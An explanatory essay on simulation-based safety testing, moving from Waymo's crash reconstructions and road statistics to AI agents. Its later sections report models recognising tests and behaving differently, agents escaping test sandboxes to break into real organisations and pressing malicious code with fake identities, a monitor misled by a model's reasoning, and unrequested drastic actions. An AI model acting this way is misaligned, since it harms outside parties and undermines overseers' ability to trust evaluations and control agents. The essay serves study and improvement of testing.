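*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) examined 72 of the 107 fatal collisions that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran an early driverless service. An engineering firm reconstructed how the vehicles had moved, without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software in simulation. The software replaced the driver whose surprising move led to the crash (the initiator) in 52 runs, and the driver who had to react (the responder) in the other 39.

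Simply replacing the original driver would not have tested much, because if that driver was speeding, a car that keeps to the limit would reach the junction later and miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers therefore shifted the car's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other driver never braked or swerved in the simulation, which made the test harder.

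The software avoided all 52 crashes in the initiator's role. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit it from behind, were unchanged.

These numbers come from a sample that included only crashes, so the software is being compared with people who had all crashed. Drivers who met the same hazards and braked in time don't appear in police files. The sample also can't contain crashes that only an automated car would cause, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. In the simulation, the sensors performed at their average level, the roads were dry, and most of the surrounding traffic was missing.

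Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later made a fairer comparison in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*. They replaced the original responders with NIEON, a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always has "eyes on the conflict". In the 16 cases where the Waymo car had faced an avoidable collision and needed emergency action, Waymo's software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for NIEON.

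The difference of two crashes in 16 between the software and NIEON could easily be chance. NIEON also starts each emergency at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so it benefits from the software's cautious driving. The software avoided 32 responder crashes, 20 of them without needing to brake or swerve hard. If those 20 are added to NIEON's 10, an attentive human who drove as cautiously as the Waymo car would have avoided 30 of the 39 crashes, compared with 32 for the software. Most of the simulated benefit therefore came from caution and attention, which drunk or distracted drivers lack.

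### Thirteen thousand emergencies

Before it started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran a much larger test. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. Almost half involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Most scenarios used sensor data that Waymo had recorded on a test track, and engineers could change the other road users' speeds or positions to make a case more urgent. The simulator imitated the car's own computer by giving each software module a running time that the module exceeds only 5% of the time on the road.

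NIEON was again the reference driver. Waymo simulated it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counted whichever worked best, although a real driver has to choose one. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the software could have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more events likely to cause serious injury. The standard was stricter in the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, because NIEON reacted faster in them. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criteria, but don't say by how much.

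They also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator passed this check if it produced at least as many collisions as the track did and if the simulated car was level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. Because the collision comparison uses only totals, false alarms could hide cases of false confidence. The track runs used only soft pedestrian and cyclist dummies, so they didn't check the simulator's results for cut-ins by other cars.

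The scenarios come with no figures for how often each one occurs on the road, and Kusano and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate a crash rate. The test therefore supported only a loose prediction, that the cars would handle other people's mistakes at least about as well as an attentive human.

### The record so far

Waymo's researchers have since compared the cars' crashes with the number human drivers would have over the same distance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their first peer-reviewed comparison, from 2024. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A second peer-reviewed comparison, at 56.7 million miles, covered 11 types of crash separately. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The reduction for serious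 injuries was 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts and assume that the human rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
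|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, even for serious injuries. The figures for single cities are less reliable. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the distance its cars drove there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no such crashes.

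There is not yet enough data to tell whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. Its total mileage is close to the RAND figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody dies, and it is based on a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven only a limited distance, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

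### Objections to the benchmark

Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The estimate is national, and the true share may differ between cities. Without the correction, the human benchmark would fall from 1,024 crashes to about 696, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

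The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raises the further difficulty that driverless cars often travel empty and so have fewer people on board to injure. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reductions in airbag deployments and injuries are similar, which supports this reply.

A third objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so an autonomous car could beat it and still be worse than a sober person in a new car. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which makes their crash rate hard to calculate. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general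 and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re led this work in collaboration with Waymo.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies. They removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents, then excluded those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved manual driving, leaving 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, answering yes or maybe for 22%.

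Sixty-four of those crashes involved a driverless Waymo car. Over about 50 million miles, that gives a crash rate 68% below the human rate, or roughly 60% to 76% below when allowing only for chance. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers would have had to count more than three times as many Waymo crashes for the two rates to match.

The results for individual cities depend more on method. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different kinds of crash and different years. IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo's comparison gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. That adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the size of the benefit in a city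 depend partly on a statistical model. In Austin, where there were few crashes, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers.

### What the simulations got right

The 2021 simulations and the road record agree on which crashes the software would prevent.

| Type of crash | Simulated fatal crashes | Injury crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | all avoided | 72 | 2 |
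| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | most avoided, four less severe | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | three unchanged, with the Waymo car in front | 169 | 88 |

Waymo's cars rarely leave the road or pull out in front of others, but they can do little to stop another driver from rear-ending them. Teoh and colleagues likewise found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

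This agreement is encouraging, but almost anyone could have predicted it without a simulator, because a car that obeys red lights and never falls asleep should have few crashes of the kinds those failures cause. Scanlon and colleagues also warned against treating their results as a full estimate of the effect on safety, so the 82% reduction in crashes on the road doesn't confirm the simulation result, in which the software avoided 82% of responder crashes. The two figures match by coincidence, since the road figure covers injuries of any severity in ordinary driving and the simulation figure covers 39 fatal crashes.

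Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which the 2022 test hardly covered. Kusano and colleagues did not count impacts to the rear of the Waymo car, reasoning that NIEON would have had the same crash. They also left out the risk that another vehicle hits the car after it brakes or swerves to avoid a first one.

### Failures that testing did not prevent

Testing can miss a harmful failure because nobody included the scenario, the simulator modelled it wrongly, or the pass criteria allowed bad behaviour. Each cause needs a different remedy.

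In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her along the road. Teoh and colleagues describe this as one of two crashes that damaged public confidence enough to shut down driverless programmes.

Cruise's engineers may never have simulated a person under the car. They may have simulated the impact with a pedestrian who fell clear of the vehicle. Or their test may have ended at the first contact, so that a car that stays stopped would score the same as one that drives on. Waymo's 2021 study, for example, scored severity by the first collision in each run. Only Cruise's scenario library and pass criteria from before the crash could show which of these happened, and the published crash data contain neither.

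Crash rates were a more general warning sign about Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, based on about three-quarters of a million miles. But crash rates don't measure what a car does after it hits someone.

Waymo has recalled its software because its cars hit gates and chains. The 2022 test covered only conflicts that other road users start, so it would not have included a closed gate. Waymo relied on other methods for such hazards, including hazard analysis and replays of recorded drives. Those methods may not have included gates and chains, or the simulated sensors may have detected a thin chain more easily than the real ones did. The public descriptions are too general to tell which. The pass criterion is a less likely cause, since any test that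 counts contacts would count hitting a gate or chain.

Another Waymo recall concerned cars that passed stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. Passing the bus is dangerous because a child may step out from in front of it, but usually no child does. A test that counts only collisions and injuries would therefore miss most of these violations, even with a perfect simulator and a school bus in every scenario. Waymo's crash statistics wouldn't show them either. A test could catch the problem only if it counted failing to stop as a failure. Waymo's published descriptions don't make clear whether its simulations had such a rule before the recall.

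In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, began investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone. The child had minor injuries. A single collision doesn't contradict the 2022 test, which allowed collisions as long as NIEON had at least as many in the same group.

But the comparison with NIEON can't show that the software should have been driving more slowly, because NIEON starts at whatever speed the software chose. This matters near schools. Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. A driver would have to react in under 0.4 seconds to avoid a collision, as in the earlier cut-in. The software and NIEON would probably both hit the child, and the software would pass the comparison. At 7 metres per second and with the same brakes, a driver who took one second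 to react would stop in 11.1 metres. Nothing published so far establishes that the 2026 crash happened this way, but the investigators could check from the car's speed and the child's position.

### From the road back to the simulator

Developers turn events on the road into new tests, including disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. After a disengagement, they have to simulate what the software would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo's engineers do this. They start a simulation from the car's position and speed just before the takeover, let the software continue with the recorded sensor data, and check whether the car's path would have crossed anyone else's. If a vehicle behind would have run into the car, they also simulate how that vehicle's driver would have reacted.

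Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions of this kind in which another road user had made the first mistake. The scenario library already covered 313 of them. The other 106, or 25%, were missing from it, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. For each gap, the engineers built a set of scenarios around the event, varying speeds and positions, and added it to the library. They then tested later software versions on these scenarios too.

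After this update, the library covered all 419 events, but only because the engineers had used those events to extend it. The 25% is more useful because the engineers had built the library before they reviewed the events. If the new scenarios covered every kind of parking manoeuvre but the other 60 events were all one-offs, about 14% of the next events would still fall outside the library. The engineers can find the actual share only by counting the uncovered events in the next batch before they extend the library again.

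The same applies to repairs. If a car no longer hits the gate that led to a recall, the repair works for that gate, but this doesn't show how often the car will meet other unanticipated objects. Scanlon and colleagues warned that relying on their 72 crashes alone would risk fitting the software too closely to those crashes. To measure progress, engineers need scenarios that the developers haven't seen, or a count of how often new kinds of failure appear per million miles.

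### Forecasts made before release

Crash counts after release can test a simulator only if the developer recorded a forecast beforehand. Publishing the forecast would let others check that it hasn't changed. Waymo could make such a forecast. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company estimates collision rates from "simulated deployments", which it runs partly by replaying recorded drives with new software. It compares those rates with human benchmarks when deciding whether the software is ready.

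A useful forecast would state

- the software version, the area and the conditions;
- the number of miles and the expected number of crashes, by type and severity;
- a range for each number, and the definitions and benchmark for judging it;
- what happens to the forecast if the software changes.

A forecast of "fewer crashes than human drivers" would be too vague to test how accurately a simulator predicts crashes on the road. Suppose a simulator predicts 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in a new city, or 14 over 20 million miles. If that rate is right, the actual count should fall between 7 and 22 about 95% of the time. Human drivers might have 76 injury crashes over the same distance. If the cars have 50, they are safer than human drivers, but the forecast was badly wrong.

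The forecast should also do better than a simple guess. In 2024, someone could have assumed that the 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles would continue. By June 2026 the reduction was 82%, so the guess would have been nearly right without any simulation. Developers could learn more from simulator forecasts where no driving record exists, such as before a company's first release, in the first snow, or on a new type of road.

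Waymo already does part of this. It publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance, and says it evaluates an outcome once it expects to have enough miles. But in June 2025 it changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes. There are good safety reasons for that, and Waymo still offers data on less severe crashes for download, but a registered forecast would have to keep its original outcomes. Waymo also combines crashes from all its software versions to get enough data. A forecast for a single version would need a separate count, and a developer might replace that version before it has driven enough miles to test the forecast.

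Even if its forecasts are good, a developer that releases only versions that pass its tests can't learn how the rejected versions would have done on the road. Some may have failed because of quirks in the simulator. Researchers could still compare released versions that passed narrowly with those that passed easily, if developers published the margins. Researchers would also need forecasts of dangerous behaviour that seldom causes a crash, such as how often a car will pass a stopped school bus.

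## Does the approach carry over to AI agents that act through software?

Some autonomous systems act only through software. An AI agent of this kind is a language model (a neural network that reads and writes text) connected to a program that runs the commands it writes. The model reads the result of each command before writing the next. Such agents can edit code, search websites or issue refunds.

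Suppose a company wants an agent to free up space on a shared disk. The agent might delete files that someone still needs, so the developers first let it work on a copy of the disk in a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that run a model's commands and limit their effect on the outside world. This is a closed-loop test, because a file that the agent deletes is missing the next time it lists the folder. The terms from vehicle testing carry over:

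| Term | Motorway car | Agent clearing a disk |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | the car, or only its planner | the language model with its instructions, tools and safeguards |
| Scenario | a cut-in at 20 metres | a nearly full disk with unlabelled files still in use |
| Actors | other drivers | the user, colleagues, other agents |
| Failure | the cars touch | the agent deletes a needed file without asking |
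| Exposure | cut-ins per 100 kilometres | such requests per 100,000 tasks |
| Operational design domain | dry motorways | the tools and accounts the agent may use |

Testers have to test the whole product, including the instructions and software around the model. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

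A software agent's failures are also harder to recognise than collisions. Someone has to judge whether a deletion, for example, was reasonable, and testers usually leave that to another language model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, to see whether the models would sabotage AI safety research. The judging model flagged a few runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of those runs and found that the judge was wrong about all of them.

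### Language models as tools and users

Copying every website and service an agent might use is harder than copying a disk. ToolEmu, a test system from 2023, had a language model write the tools' responses instead of running the tools. Petri, a current open-source program, gives one model, the "auditor", a description of a scenario. The auditor then sends the agent messages as the user and makes up the results of the agent's commands. Souly and colleagues found that an auditor without enough guidance could invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results.

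Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 120,000 records of coding agents at work inside OpenAI. They let the simulating model read the original record, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up earlier tool responses, and read network services without changing them. Another model then saw a real and a simulated ending and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

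The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might do better. As with realistic images of traffic, a convincing simulation also doesn't prove that the tested system behaves as it would in real use. The stronger evidence is that the same model misbehaved at similar rates in the simulated environment and in real use.

Another problem is that simulated users can be easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative, gave more information at the start, and objected less when something went wrong. An agent that succeeds with them may therefore still fail with real customers.

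Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Switching the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an average over all users would hide the test's lower reliability for these groups.

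A test score can also miss these faults. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent can still complete the task and get full marks, even though the test no longer checks whether it would have asked for the number.

### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may detect from its instructions, files or tool responses that it is being tested, and behave differently than it would in deployment. The gap between its behaviour in testing and in deployment then depends on the agent as well as the simulator.

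Suppose an agent fails in a share *a* of tasks when it thinks it is in a test and in a share *b* when it thinks the situation is real. It takes a share *q* of test tasks and a share *r* of real tasks for tests. If nothing else differs, the failure rate is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* in testing and *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* in use, so the error of the test is

(*q* − *r*)(*a* − *b*).

In a hypothetical example, two versions of an agent each fail 0.1% of the tasks they classify as tests and 2% of the tasks they classify as real. Each version also misclassifies 5% of real tasks as tests.

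| | Tests it recognises | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 0.29% | 1.9% |
| Version B | 99% | 0.12% | 1.9% |

Version B looks more than twice as safe as A, but it is only better at recognising tests. Developers therefore can't measure the gap between test and deployment behaviour for one model and assume that it applies to the next. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or behave badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

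Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise tests by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking which came from tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, depending on the kind of test, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The format, such as an exam-style question, often revealed that a record came from a test.

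A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The researchers therefore also counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it follows its developers' intentions. They used two groups of alignment tests, one of which came from *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025. Such mentions appeared in 1.2% of runs in one group and 26.8% in the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

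*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on how often it recognises tests, and its answers to a direct question as something closer to an upper bound. For GPT-5.2, the true share of recognised tests could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to almost 100% in one group, and from about 27% to almost 100% in the other.

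A model's failure to mention being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested in AISI's scenarios, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against the same inference, although the Beam model mentioned tests about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines the internal activity of six openly available models. For each model, a simple classifier could use this activity to rank a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore carry information about whether a prompt is a test, but this doesn't show that they use it.

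None of these measurements gives the difference between *a* and *b*. In a later OpenAI post, researchers write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. Testers can see how much this awareness matters in a particular case by replaying the same situation and changing only whether the model has reason to believe it is being tested.

Anthropic replayed runs in which its Claude models had attacked real companies during tests. One research model backed off within ten turns in 5.5% of replays. It always backed off when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and never when they inserted one that it was a simulation. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted against the company in 69% of unmodified replays, in 67% when a registration record showed that the business was real, and in 23% when a notice said that access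 was not permitted. Believing that the target was real therefore had a much larger effect on the first model than on Opus 4.7, though an inserted statement may affect a model more than a conclusion it reaches itself.

### More realistic tests

Souly and colleagues distinguish between models recognising a test from its environment, such as fake tool responses, and recognising it from the task. They improved the environment by copying the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model tested could then tell simulated work from real work only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models still recognised the sabotage tests, often because the tasks were so sensitive.

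Better tool responses can't remove that clue. The clue would matter less if the same tasks also came up in real use, because the model would then suspect a test there too, and *r* would rise along with *q*.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's auditor more convincing. At each turn, the auditor drafted several possible actions, and a copy of the tested model criticised them and chose the most realistic. The table shows how often the tested model judged the complete test more realistic than a record of real use. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test 50% of the time.

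| Tested model | Original audit | Improved audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The improved audits also found different failures. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, because the more realistic situations no longer provoked it into drastic steps such as emailing a regulator without being asked. Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more, because it went along with some harmful requests that arrived as part of routine work, although it had refused openly harmful ones. The audits also drifted further from the scenarios the testers intended. When the researchers used the same computing time for longer audits with several branches, they found worse behaviour in less realistic situations. Such audits may be preferable for finding faults, but testers need realistic situations to predict how a model will behave in use.

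### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid much of the problem by starting from real use. They take conversations with the previous ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is a forecast of how often it will occur after release.

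The conversations already account for exposure, or how often each situation arises, because more common requests appear in them more often. GPT-5.2 also rarely identified these simulations as tests. On all three of the researchers' measures, the rate at which it did so was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the release. They also compared the forecasts with tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. In the comparable cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, and the tests got it right 54% of the time.

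The simple guess that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat it for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. They were more useful when something did change, beating it in 8 of 11 such cases.

The worst forecast was of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they split each error into parts, much as the equation in the first section does for a simulator's error. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, so any difference from real use had to come from the environment, not the mix of requests. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about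 2.5 instead of 21.

These results cover only single replies in ordinary chats, without file attachments or business customers. They provide little evidence about an agent that receives new tools, because users haven't yet asked the old model to do what the new one can. Rare failures are also easy to miss, since a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for such failures.

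Outsiders can try the method without a company's private records. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### When a test reaches real systems

A simulated car can't hit anyone, but an agent in a sandbox uses the same kinds of commands as a deployed agent, and only the isolation keeps its actions from having real effects. In July and August 2026, three organisations reported tests in which agents had acted on real systems.

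OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for solutions to their test tasks.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a different cause. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude models broke into systems at three organisations. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it searched 141,006 old runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and it later found a fourth case that the search had missed.

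AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

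All three organisations had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the figure of 10 in 122 doesn't measure how often products in use fail. The tests also gave agents reasons to look elsewhere for a solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents broke the rules in other runs too. When Anthropic replayed one of its cases and gave the model a command for ending the task, the model used the command every time, within four turns of its original target going offline.

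Anthropic first concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless about possible harm. Tests that rely on a model's stated beliefs may therefore mislead. One of Anthropic's new monitoring methods would have missed the attack by its Mythos 5 model, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

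Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. In a simulated copy of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems could be much lower.

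The table lists the main changes afterwards. Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Organisation | Isolation | Monitoring | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | stronger sandboxes and stricter limits on internet access | checks on the reasoning of its most capable models in all tests and reinforcement learning with tools | training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken |
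| Anthropic | no internet by default, with a check before every test | a program that blocks escape attempts and ends the run | explicit limits in the instructions, and proof that a solution exists |
| AISI | finer network controls, and a specific reason for any internet access | monitoring during each run that can block actions | checks that the intended solution works |

Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until the testers agreed to similar rules. These measures make tests safer, but some make them less realistic. Testing an agent without internet access doesn't show how it would behave on real websites, and if a monitor ends the run at the first suspicious command, testers don't learn whether the agent would have stopped by itself.

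### Which methods transfer?

Searching for dangerous scenarios carries over most directly to software agents, and Petri already does it. But a search that finds no failures is harder to interpret for an agent than for a car. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, yet they warn that a model might attempt it only when confident that it wouldn't be caught. More runs won't reveal such behaviour if the model is never that confident during testing.

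Paired comparison with real use is in some ways easier for software, because OpenAI can rerun a hundred thousand conversations, while a carmaker needs a track and a driver for each pair. But the comparison depends on good records of real use, which a company releasing its first agent doesn't have yet.

Staged release, as with cars that begin with safety drivers, also carries over to software agents. Developers can start with few users and narrow permissions and collect evidence quickly. If 30,000 tasks produce no failure, the failure probability per task is below about 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. This assumes that the tasks are independent, but the agents in OpenAI's incident passed discoveries to one another, so a flaw that one agent found became available to many. The figure also stops applying when developers grant wider permissions, because tests of an agent that can only read a disk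 provide no evidence about which files it would delete if it could.

Estimates of rare failures have the weakest basis. Importance sampling and splitting require testers to know how common each situation is. Past conversations provide this information for ordinary chats but almost none for research sabotage, because developers probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks in question, as Souly and colleagues note. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent how a system behaves in use is an open research problem.
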